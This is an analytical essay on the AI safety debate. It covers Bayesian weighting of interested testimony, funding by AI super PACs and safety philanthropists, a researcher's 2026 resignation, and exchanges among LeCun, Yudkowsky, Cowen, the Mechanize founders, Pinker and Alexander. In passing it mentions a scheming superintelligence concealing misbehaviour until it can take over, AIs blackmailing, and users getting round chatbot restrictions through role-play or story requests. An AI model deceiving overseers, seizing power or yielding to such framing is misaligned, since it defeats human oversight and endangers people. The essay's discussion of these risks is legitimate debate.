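Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much a motive should count. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI is safe, and an investor tells you that it is. You need to ask how likely he would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Say he would call AI safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't, because he has something to sell either way. The chance that AI is safe, given that he says so, is then

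(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%.

His statement has shifted your estimate by about one percentage point. Now suppose that an expert with no stake would say "safe" 80% of the time if AI is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. The same calculation gives 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. It would take about 26 investors like him, each judging independently, to shift your estimate as much as this one expert. But investors who own shares in the same companies and socialize with each other don't judge independently.

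The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a common mistake. The investor's reassurance made you slightly more inclined to believe that AI is safe. An advocate who reasons "he's an investor, so AI is probably dangerous" has gone in the wrong direction, because bias makes the reassurance nearly useless as evidence of safety but doesn't make it evidence of danger. Reassurance would be evidence of danger if it came from someone who offers it more often when there is danger, like a firm that only advertises its safety record after an accident.

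The result is also different if the investor gives a warning. On the same figures, he would call AI unsafe 5% of the time if it is safe and 10% of the time if it isn't, so his warning raises the probability that AI is unsafe from 50% to 67%. People rightly give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests, so critics of AI safety have good reason to look for evidence that the warnings are profitable.

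All of this applies only when you are relying on someone's word, since a shareholding doesn't make a published argument any better or worse. But a person can offer several sound arguments and leave out the inconvenient ones, and a reader who doesn't know the subject won't notice. Knowing who pays the author is then a good reason to also read an opponent, who will supply the missing arguments.

### Who pays whom

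Leading the Future is the largest of the industry's super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. When it launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the group would also help to counter the case for regulation made by Hinton and Bengio, so its donors are paying to influence the argument as well as the elections.

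Leading the Future told the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million in 2025. The total had reached $75.54 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna had given $75 million of it. The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is also backed by an AI company.

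| Donor | Recipient | Known gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to Public First | $20 million by July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |

The industry's spending has achieved little. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* that the Brockmans dropped a second gift of $25 million. Greg Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible about the distraction. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. It had just over $20 million left after the November elections, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

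In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the safety groups as "far behind industry fundraising". That was fair overall, but an advocate who presents the contest as billionaires against volunteers leaves out its most expensive race. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, but Bores lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred any use of its gift to the nonprofit on elections.

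Philanthropists fund much of the rest of the safety movement. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men are investors in Anthropic. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated rogue OpenAI agents. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of this funding depends on AI companies going public. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, found another nonprofit close to the movement paying for news coverage of AI.

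People inside the movement worry about this too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a list of questions for safety funders, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI". The critic Kevin Bass (2026) goes much further. He claims that Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion, an unconfirmed figure, and that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". Even by his own account, the money comes from a shareholder's foundation and reaches METR through other organisations, so "conflict of interest" would be reasonable but "payroll" is wrong.

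A funder who owns Anthropic shares would lose heavily if governments stopped companies from building advanced AI. He therefore has a motive to go easy on Anthropic, and perhaps to favour rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. He has much less motive to tell people that the industry might kill them. His shares are a good reason to doubt a group he supports when it calls Anthropic's latest model safe, but a poor reason to doubt it when it calls the model dangerous. Salaried researchers have more of a motive to warn of danger, because there would be fewer jobs for them if people stopped worrying about AI. Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" therefore has some merit as a criticism of the researchers, but very little as a criticism of their funders.

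### A resignation and two stories about money

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Within days the posts had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

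Claims that money was behind the posts followed almost as quickly. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Parker Thayer, a researcher, called them the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer had noticed that well-known doomers shared the posts within minutes, that the safety groups and Anthropic have some of the same backers, and that the resignation came shortly before a radical AI bill. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company himself, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had long been under way.

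Thayer was right about the shared backers, but the rest of his evidence is weak. People who have warned about AI for years would naturally share a resignation like this one as soon as they saw it, with or without instructions. It would also be odd for investors in Anthropic to fund a campaign for regulation that would wipe out their own investment, as his theory claims. A campaign for mild rules that favour Anthropic would make more sense, but that isn't what he described.

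Later that month, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) gave the critics a stronger argument. It cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a PR firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. If the sources are right, he misled people, and it is fair to question his honesty when he asks the public to believe what he saw at work. But his most important claim doesn't depend on his honesty alone, because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and had good reason to stay quiet, had backed him within hours.

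Tyler Johnston replied to the critics on 25 September by examining their financial backing. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts attacking the safety movement, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts using each line spiked after Coxon's resignation. The loudest accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm a16z, several other political groups and the White House. Johnston concluded that the accusation fits the accusers just as much as their targets.

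This is the most careful accusation about money that either side made that month. Johnston names organisations whose funding is on record, concedes that safety groups are well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", and says that some of the heaviest posters have no known ties to the industry. But he searched for the attacks and then looked at who was making them, which can show that industry accounts took part but not how much of the backlash would have happened without them. A sudden spike is also to be expected after a post with 170 million views. Quick criticism by investors doesn't prove that somebody planned the backlash, just as quick sharing by doomers doesn't prove that somebody planned Coxon's resignation.

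### Alexander's three tests

Three weeks later, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes the risk of extinction seriously, argued against several versions of the cynical story in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In one, companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. In another, they want to distract people from nearer harms. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its biggest firms. Alexander calls all of these "clearly false" and gives three reasons, which can also serve as tests of anyone's sincerity.

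Alexander first asks whether experts with nothing to gain agree. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. He also cites people who gave something up to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

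The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry. It doesn't quite support Alexander's stronger claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those inside the companies, which would need a comparison between the two groups. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers how many of the researchers expect people to die.

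The second test is whether the views came before the money. Amodei passes easily. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, he took part in a recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to handle the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety. A man who held a belief for years before it could make him rich probably holds it sincerely. His company's interests may still have affected which laws he now favours, since one person can be both a Baptist and a Bootlegger, in Andreessen's terms.

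Finally, Alexander says that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that warns the public that its product could kill them gives them a reason to ban it. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders did propose a ban on superintelligence. This is the weakest of the three tests, because companies often do foolish things. For example, the donors to Leading the Future spent a fortune and made AI money an election issue, which they surely didn't intend.

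### The same tests for optimistic investors

Optimists do reasonably well on the first test. Just over half of the researchers in Grace's survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but a large minority put it lower, and most of that minority don't work for an AI company. Johnston's posters without industry ties are further evidence that plenty of people are hopeful about AI without owning a stake in it, so money can't be the whole explanation. However, a researcher who puts the chance at 5% isn't agreeing with Andreessen that the extinction hypothesis is unscientific, and the 72% who want safety research to get more priority also differ from him.

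The second test often gives no result. Andreessen has been founding or funding technology companies since the 1990s, so we can't compare his current views with any he held before he had a financial interest in technology. In an essay against inferring motives from money, Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". The remark is accurate and funny, but it invites the same inference that Alexander condemns when critics apply it to Amodei. LeCun was calling the warnings overblown years before he had that company, so it isn't the source of his opinion. He was working for Meta at the time, though, so his record is weaker evidence of disinterest than Amodei's.

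Sometimes there is direct evidence of what a person cared about. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article in which Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an adviser at OpenAI in 2017, recalls proposing a coalition of labs to prevent a dangerous arms race. Hedley says Brockman always returned to two questions: how OpenAI could raise more money, and "How do we win?" An accusation of greed needs this kind of evidence of what someone said when the choice came up, which a list of his investments can't provide. Still, this is one man's memory of old meetings, and Brockman's rival had hired him. A sincere optimist running a young company would also have asked how to raise money.

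Optimistic investors do worst on the third test. Playing down the danger and paying to keep regulators away would make financial sense for someone who owns AI companies. Investors would therefore take the same public position whether they were sincere or cared only about money. They are like the investor in the Bayes example, who says "safe" almost regardless of the facts. Advocates can fairly give his assurances very little weight, and say so.

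It is fair to tell voters that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million to a group that fights AI regulation while their firm invests in AI, and to add that Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side. It is also fair to ask people what they own if they want others to take their word. But neither the donations nor the investments show that Andreessen calls AI safe because he is an investor.

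## Do safety advocates dismiss optimists as unserious instead of answering them?

Some safety advocates attribute optimism to carelessness rather than greed. They say that optimists haven't thought about the subject or don't care whether their arguments are good. This accusation is harder to check than one about a financial interest, which may be disclosed. It is also tempting to make, because some optimists do argue badly, and an advocate who has answered the same point many times will want to stop. In three well-known exchanges, someone usually did answer the optimist, but often not the person who had dismissed him.

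### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

In April 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Yudkowsky on Twitter that his scaremongering was hurting people. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook and had "contributed to a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". He added that LeCun's conduct couldn't excuse his own, and that people should be told about a falling asteroid even if the news depresses teenagers. LeCun answered that Yudkowsky was scaremongering about an asteroid that doesn't exist.

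The debate did turn to whether the danger exists. LeCun argued that societies already use laws to control corporations, which are more capable than any one person, and could control AI in a similar way. He wrote elsewhere that machines would want to dominate us only if somebody designed them to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". He thought that arguing about the safety of human-level AI before anyone has a plausible design for it is like "discussing the sex of angels", and that the worst that can happen is that nobody finds a safe design and so nobody deploys human-level AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he made a similar argument in a talk that June, saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because it hadn't been invented, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

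Yudkowsky answered the comparison with corporations by arguing that a group of people isn't much cleverer than its best member. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, once beat a huge team of players led by four grandmasters, and Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees together surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. If he is right, our success in governing corporations is little evidence that we could govern something far cleverer than we are. A reader who mostly sided with him objected that chess allows only one move at a time, whereas a carmaker can give every extra worker something different to do. Another replied that a deceptive AI would be looking for loopholes in the law, and that finding them is more like chess.

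Yudkowsky's part of the exchange does fairly well on the four checks. The remark about Facebook targets LeCun personally, and its accuracy is doubtful, because LeCun ran AI research and it isn't clear how much responsibility he had for what the company's feeds did to teenagers. But Yudkowsky said outright that the remark justified nothing, and he gave LeCun an argument to answer.

Mowshowitz, who published the exchange with a commentary, was less patient. He called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense" and told readers they must recognise that LeCun was "acting in bad faith". He also promised not to write about LeCun again unless LeCun changed his views or became much more important. He did relay one good answer, that the East India Company, an early corporation, acquired armies and took control of a large part of the world's population. But "bad faith" is an accusation of dishonesty, which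 a weak argument doesn't prove, because people often sincerely believe weak arguments.

Mowshowitz's summary was also inaccurate. One reader objected that LeCun hadn't said there was zero threat, only that the problem looked manageable and that we could reconsider if things went badly. Mowshowitz edited a line in response, but his commentary still has LeCun saying that corporate law leaves "zero risk". LeCun had invited this reading by saying that the worst outcome was a machine nobody deploys. Still, someone in the same discussion pointed out that "there is no threat" is a different claim from "we will see the threat and stop". Whether the second claim is true depends on how much warning we get and on whether a company like Meta would give up a product it couldn't make safe. An advocate can argue with LeCun about both without mentioning his character.

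### Explaining LeCun instead

Other readers focused more on what was wrong with LeCun. One called him a troll. Another suggested that he wasn't trying very hard, because people don't when they think they outrank their opponents. This reader thought that if a ban on large AI models gained political support, LeCun would take his critics more seriously, think harder and realise that AI research is dangerous. Someone replied that he would more likely use the extra effort to find cleverer reasons for not believing it. Another reader quoted Upton Sinclair's remark about men whose pay keeps them from seeing a point. Another guessed that LeCun wrote partly for Facebook's human resources department, and someone sensibly replied that a man in that position could just say nothing.

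These theories contradict each other, and nobody offered evidence for any of them beyond LeCun's tweets. Like Sinclair's Razor, most of them also assume that the arguments should convince him. A simpler explanation is that he disagrees and that Twitter is a poor place to explain why. One reader did say that people were being uncharitable to a man who, "for God's sake", had won a Turing Award. This reader added that LeCun saw safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft or cars safe, and had a rough plan for building advanced AI safely. Critics who wanted to show that he was wrong could have started by addressing that plan.

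LeCun is in a weak position to complain. He wrote that scientists learn to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review, an obvious dig at the self-taught Yudkowsky. In a post from the same month, which DailyAI reproduced, he described the idea of a "hard take-off" as "preposterously stupid". In that scenario, humanity is doomed the minute somebody switches on a superintelligence. There he was at least criticising a claim, though he was wrong to add that it was the *only* reason people worried. The Decoder reports that he called people who predict an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults". He also admitted that he had "giggled" at a post that attributed Elon Musk's warnings to a saviour complex and called Bengio a hopelessly naive idealist. By the fourth check, he has to accept amateur psychology about himself, though that doesn't make the psychology correct.

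### "The Dial of Progress"

In June 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz tried a kinder explanation of optimists in "The Dial of Progress". Marc Andreessen had just published the first of his two essays. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, described it as an attack on doomers. The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to a public statement about extinction risk. Mowshowitz called both men highly intelligent and well-meaning, said their arguments seemed "bizarrely poor", and asked what was going on.

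Mowshowitz theorized that the optimists think the public can't handle nuance. In their view, society has a single dial that controls how freely people can build and invent, and a warning about any one technology turns it down for everything, including housing, energy and medicine. Someone who believes this will cheer for progress in public without caring much whether each argument is true, and will raise any worries about extinction privately with officials and experts. Mowshowitz thought this picture of politics was partly right. He said he would turn the dial up himself, despite the danger from AI, because a more prosperous society would make better decisions.

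Mowshowitz had some evidence for the theory in Cowen's case. In March 2020, the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves with Covid in isolation. Cowen objected that in practice this would turn into letting the virus run wild, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". This shows that Cowen thinks about how the public will simplify an idea, but he could do that and still believe everything he writes about AI. Mowshowitz offered no comparable evidence about Andreessen.

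The theory is also hard to test. One reader said that Cowen argues with plenty of nuance about immigration and the role of the state. Mowshowitz replied that the theory allows for some nuance, which makes it hard to imagine what Cowen could write that would count against it. Another reader thought it more likely that Cowen and Andreessen were doing "normal motivated reasoning", which means picking a conclusion and then looking for arguments. That explanation is simpler but also hard to test. A critic on another forum disputed the idea of the dial, pointing out that governments had slowed down nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping the rest of technology.

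Mowshowitz listed *Bulverism* among the bad habits he wanted people to drop. It is C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that a person is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. "The Dial of Progress" is a polite example. It offers a theory of why Cowen might say false things about AI, and mentions "known or obvious knock-down counterarguments" to what optimists say, but doesn't give any. Mowshowitz had published a long response to Cowen's case in March, so he wasn't using the theory to avoid replying, but someone who read only the June essay wouldn't learn which of Cowen's claims are false.

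The essay ends with a proposed deal for optimists. Advocates might campaign harder for progress in other fields, and might ask companies to spend as much on safety as on making AI more powerful, instead of asking them to slow down. In return, optimists would discuss what they really think. The offer is generous, but Cowen could hardly accept it without agreeing that he hadn't meant what he said. Another reader suggested simply emailing Cowen, since he reads everything he gets and nearly always replies.

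Hanson complained in the comments that "expecting human extinction" was a poor summary of his view. He expects our descendants to change a great deal, perhaps into machines, and he asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we differ from them. Mowshowitz apologised for not checking first and rewrote the passage to make clear that "extinction" was Mowshowitz's own word for the future Hanson expects. Hanson still thought the new version exaggerated how far the machines' values would differ from ours. The accuracy check should work this way, and Mowshowitz should have repeated it six months later, before stating what Beff Jezos believed.

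### Cowen's complaint about Alexander

Alexander accused Cowen of a fallacy, roughly that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will be fine. In *Thursday assorted links*, a March post on his blog, Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is going to happen anyway, as well as the danger of falling behind China and the difficulty of making AI safer before we have seen more of it. He also said Alexander hadn't considered Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put sensible odds on the outcomes.

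Some of these omissions matter less than Cowen suggests. Competition with China and the popularity of chatbots affect whether anyone can stop AI, but they don't make it less likely to kill us, so Alexander could leave them out of a post about the size of the danger without misrepresenting anybody. Omitting the remark about learning from more advanced systems matters more, because that remark is a good argument about safety.

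Alexander was right that not knowing the odds is no reason to feel safe, whether Cowen or Verdon appeals to uncertainty. But Cowen may have meant that stopping AI also has unknown consequences, so we have to choose without knowing the odds either way. If so, Alexander's summary of his argument as "Therefore it will be fine" was an unfair caricature.

Cowen also dismissed arguments instead of answering them. He wrote that people in Washington weren't panicking about AI and wouldn't start if they read every LessWrong post, and that it was fine to "toss that point out in a single observation" rather than go through one of the forum's "lengthy circumlocutions". Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence suggests that this claim needed more argument. Cowen also mocked the signers of Tegmark's pause letter for including too few clergy, politicians and historians, which has no bearing on whether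 a pause was a good idea.

### The Mechanize essay

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, published a much more detailed challenge in November 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no text on which safety advocates agree. They therefore respond to the closest thing to one, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs preferences very unlike ours, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

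In the essay, Barnett and colleagues first criticise the book's evidence. They say its main chapter on this argument devotes about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 to an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research. The book's online appendix does list bad behaviour by real AIs, such as blackmail and antisemitic rants, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices and therefore poor evidence of alien motives.

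Next the critics reject the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution could shape our brains only through our genes, which contain little information and nothing we learn during our lives. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The critics think this resembles human learning more than evolution, and that you mostly do get what you train for. They also deny that humanity has only one try. They expect AIs to spend a long time strong enough to resist control in some situations but too weak to take over, and they think developers can find and fix problems during that period, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

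The essay ends by calling the book "more theology than science". This is a label, similar to Andreessen's "cult", but it comes after the arguments, and the three writers explain that they mean untestable reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings that leads to a day of judgement. They also warn against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

### How advocates replied

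Somebody reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, and it received a score of 108, so this audience didn't vote it down. The best reply there was about gradient descent. The commenter argued that developers can adjust every number in a network, but they do so with a simple measure of error and a standard rule for updating, both short enough to fit into DNA. In practice they "define some loss functions on vibes and see what works". Being able to change every number doesn't mean knowing which changes will produce the motives you want. This is a serious problem for the essay, because its argument that you get what you train for relies heavily on that control.

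Another advocate answered the "one try" argument by accepting most of it. The advocate agreed that developers are gradually getting better at making weak models behave, but said there will still be a first model that could take over if it tried, and that practice on weaker models doesn't remove that test. LeCun's comparison with turbojets has the same weakness. Engineers could make turbojets safe by studying failures because no engine failure killed all the engineers.

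The dispute about evidence is more evenly balanced. One reader argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until AIs are very capable, so its absence today proves little. Barnett and his co-authors would say that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. In an older argument with Barnett, an advocate had replied that if an optimist and a pessimist predict the same things until the last step, no earlier evidence can favour either, and the optimist's theory is just as untestable. Barnett answered that anybody who is very confident of doom ought to be able to predict something surprising along the way. I think both points hold, and together they count against near-certainty on either side, which is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky than for an advocate who puts the chance of doom at 10%.

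One reader called the argument about alien preferences "a red herring". He said a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, so the essay should have answered the best version of the case rather than the one in the book. When someone asked where to find the best version, he mentioned Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's videos, then said he was "not the person to go to" for it. His reply is a strong example of what the Mechanize founders complained about. But scholars often have to piece a position together from several texts, and optimists have no standard argument either, since LeCun, Andreessen and Verdon would struggle to agree on one.

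The tone was mixed. A reader who respected people on both sides found the essay "angsty" and compared it to meat eaters attacking vegans out of irritation. Another blamed Yudkowsky and Soares for the hostility, and said Yudkowsky had recently claimed that people who expect human-level AI to take more than 30 years are no "smarter than a potted plant". If he said that, the remark is inaccurate and insults people instead of answering their arguments. Elsewhere, somebody suggested that the three held their views because of their company. An advocate objected that they had held similar views well before founding it, and another found an old comment in which Barnett made much the same predictions but sounded far gloomier.

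### Telling a critic to read the literature

One reply to the Mechanize essay said that its insistence on empirical evidence was "something Eliezer anticipated in the sequences, unsurprisingly", and linked to a page on "logical rudeness". The Sequences are hundreds of essays on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. When someone asked which other kind of evidence the essay had neglected, the commenter quoted three places where it had demanded empirical evidence, but didn't name any other kind. Another reader explained the point for him in a few sentences.

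It is sometimes fair to tell critics to go and read something. A physicist doesn't have to teach thermodynamics to every inventor of a perpetual motion machine, and someone who reviews a book should have read it. The request is reasonable when the advocate names a particular passage that addresses the objection and can summarize its argument in a sentence or two. It becomes deflection when the advocate points to a whole body of writing, or when a critic who has read the recommended book, as the Mechanize founders had, is then told that the real argument is somewhere else.

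Advocates could often answer an optimist in less time than the reading would take. In the comments under the LeCun exchange, a reader warned advocates not to assume they had already dealt with every suggestion beginning "but what if we just". He suggested, for example, that a chatbot that seems to understand ethics could supervise a more powerful AI. Someone answered that users regularly get around a chatbot's ethical restrictions by asking it to pretend to be evil or to write a story, and that people and dogs often know a rule without following it. This was a good reply, short enough for a tweet, but the commenter then weakened it a little by attributing LeCun's failure to see the point to his salary.

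LeCun, an optimist, dismisses critics in the same way when he advises them to get a PhD and survive peer review. He is requiring them to earn credentials he already has before anyone considers their arguments.

### Advocates who answered at length

Many people on the safety side have taken optimists seriously. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a LessWrong post by someone who disagreed with much of what LeCun said, calls him "articulate / thoughtful" and mostly quotes him. Another forum post, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, sets out the case that he and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng made against a pause. After LeCun appeared in the Munk Debate in 2023, a safety advocate listed points on which the advocate and LeCun might really disagree. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford argue politely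 about effective altruism and the movement to speed up progress, after a joke about hoping Andreessen won't read it and polarise everybody again.

Hanson also got a long rebuttal on LessWrong. In the discussion, the rebuttal's author addressed whether companies would notice an AI misbehaving, without attacking Hanson's character. He said from experience that software firms catch the bugs that cost them money but miss a great many others. He added that a scheming superintelligence would have no reason to hurt revenue before it was ready to take over.

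In the Mechanize discussion, an optimist and a pessimist discussed a bet on extinction. A pessimist who wins such a bet can't collect, so the optimist has to pay first. The optimist offered to pay $1,000 and receive $2,000, adjusted for the growth of a global stock fund, at the end of 2034. Those terms suit the pessimist only if she thinks it more likely than not that by then everyone will be dead or money will have stopped mattering. The pessimist was interested, but said she was busy and asked to put it off for a month or two.

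## What did the Pinker and Alexander quarrel of 2026 show about double standards?

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, who admired each other's writing, quarrelled in public about insults. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and an optimist, had expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was a safety advocate. He said that Pinker attacked people who worry about AI, and Pinker said that he attacked only their ideas. Both were partly right, and both did some of what they objected to.

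### From a challenge to a 52-minute essay

On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". In a second post that day he listed what he considered Pinker's main contributions to the public discussion. He said Pinker had made or boosted claims that advocates fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and that their beliefs are insensitive to people with more immediate worries about AI. He also listed "paranoid", "laughed out of the room" and "every other dirty attack he can think of".

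Pinker (2026) replied six days later in the online magazine Quillette with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which quoted both posts and declined the debate. He wrote that he would *delope*, a duelling term for firing into the ground. He thought debates with an audience vote reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who turns up. He apologised for "any inadvertent offence", called Alexander's integrity "inspiring", and said he had never criticised Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". But he stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomer scenarios, and said Alexander was taking criticism of an idea personally.

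On 6 October, Alexander (2026) conceded in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because California law forbids duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and promised to answer the four arguments in Pinker's letter before "directly impugning" his honor.

Pinker did not respond until 23 November, when Quillette published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He called its opening section "Really? Really?". Alexander had earlier imagined reading Pinker's sentences back to him on a stage and asking that after each one. Pinker put the words above a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons.

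### What Pinker had said before

Pinker's denial is narrower than the accusation. Alexander complained about attacks on "us", and Pinker answered that he had never attacked "you".

The evidence supports the narrow denial fairly well. When The New York Times wrote about Alexander, Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, rated his essays above 99% of mainstream opinion pieces and regretted that the newspaper saw him only through its political obsessions. Pinker's statement to Alexander that they had never disagreed in public is also defensible. They took different sides in a 2022 argument about language models, but by email, and the essay Pinker published from it was part of an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

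Pinker had criticised the group, however. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of AI extinction "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, the history of technology and "real AI". He says that people who hold these discussions share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which "jumped the shark" when they went from preventing malaria to planning for trillions of uploaded minds. Tyler Cowen, who posted the passage, found it harsh but said his own view was not far from it. Alexander is among the best-known writers in both communities, so he could reasonably feel that Pinker meant him.

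The passage does contain an argument. Pinker criticizes the habit of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious assumption after another, and long chains like this are indeed weak. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8⁵). But 33% is also the top of the range that Alexander gives for extinction, so an advocate could accept Pinker's point and still be very worried.

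The accusation about maleness may have a similar origin. In his 2022 essay, Pinker objected to people imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The alpha male is the imagined machine, and Pinker was arguing that solving problems doesn't require wanting to rule anyone. Advocates usually reply that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a machine could seek power without lusting after it. A fan of Pinker's books complained at the time that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew this reply. "We're only scared of AI because we're male" would be an unfair summary of the 2022 essay, though Alexander may have had another post in mind.

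The rest of the list is harder to check because Alexander paraphrased the posts, quoting only the phrase "unconventional lifestyles". He also didn't separate what Pinker wrote from what Pinker shared. Someone who shares an article containing a sneer boosts the sneer either way, but he does something terrible only if he shares it because of the sneer and not for its arguments about AI. Pinker responded that his main contribution had been his arguments, but someone can publish good arguments and also pass on insults.

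### Ridiculing an idea and ridiculing its holder

Pinker is right that calling a scenario preposterous is different from insulting the people who believe it. If they were the same, nobody could call any belief silly, and advocates would have to stop calling LeCun's beliefs silly.

One way to tell criticism of an argument from an attack on a person is to ask whether it affects how a listener will hear that person's next argument. A listener who agrees that one scenario is "preposterous" can still give the next one a fair hearing. But a listener who accepts that someone is "paranoid" will discount their next warning too. Remarks about sex or living arrangements have the same effect and have even less to do with AI. "A bad epistemic habit" falls somewhere between, since people repeat their habits, but a critic can point to examples of the habit, and the accused can defend their reasoning or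 improve it.

A word used to criticize an idea still has to be accurate. Pinker's example of a preposterous scenario was an AI that makes paperclips and consumes our bodies as raw materials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this story famous as a thought experiment about how a very capable machine could have a worthless goal, and few people offer it as a forecast, so it is easy to mock. Mocking it doesn't justify calling "most" of the other scenarios preposterous, because they don't depend on it.

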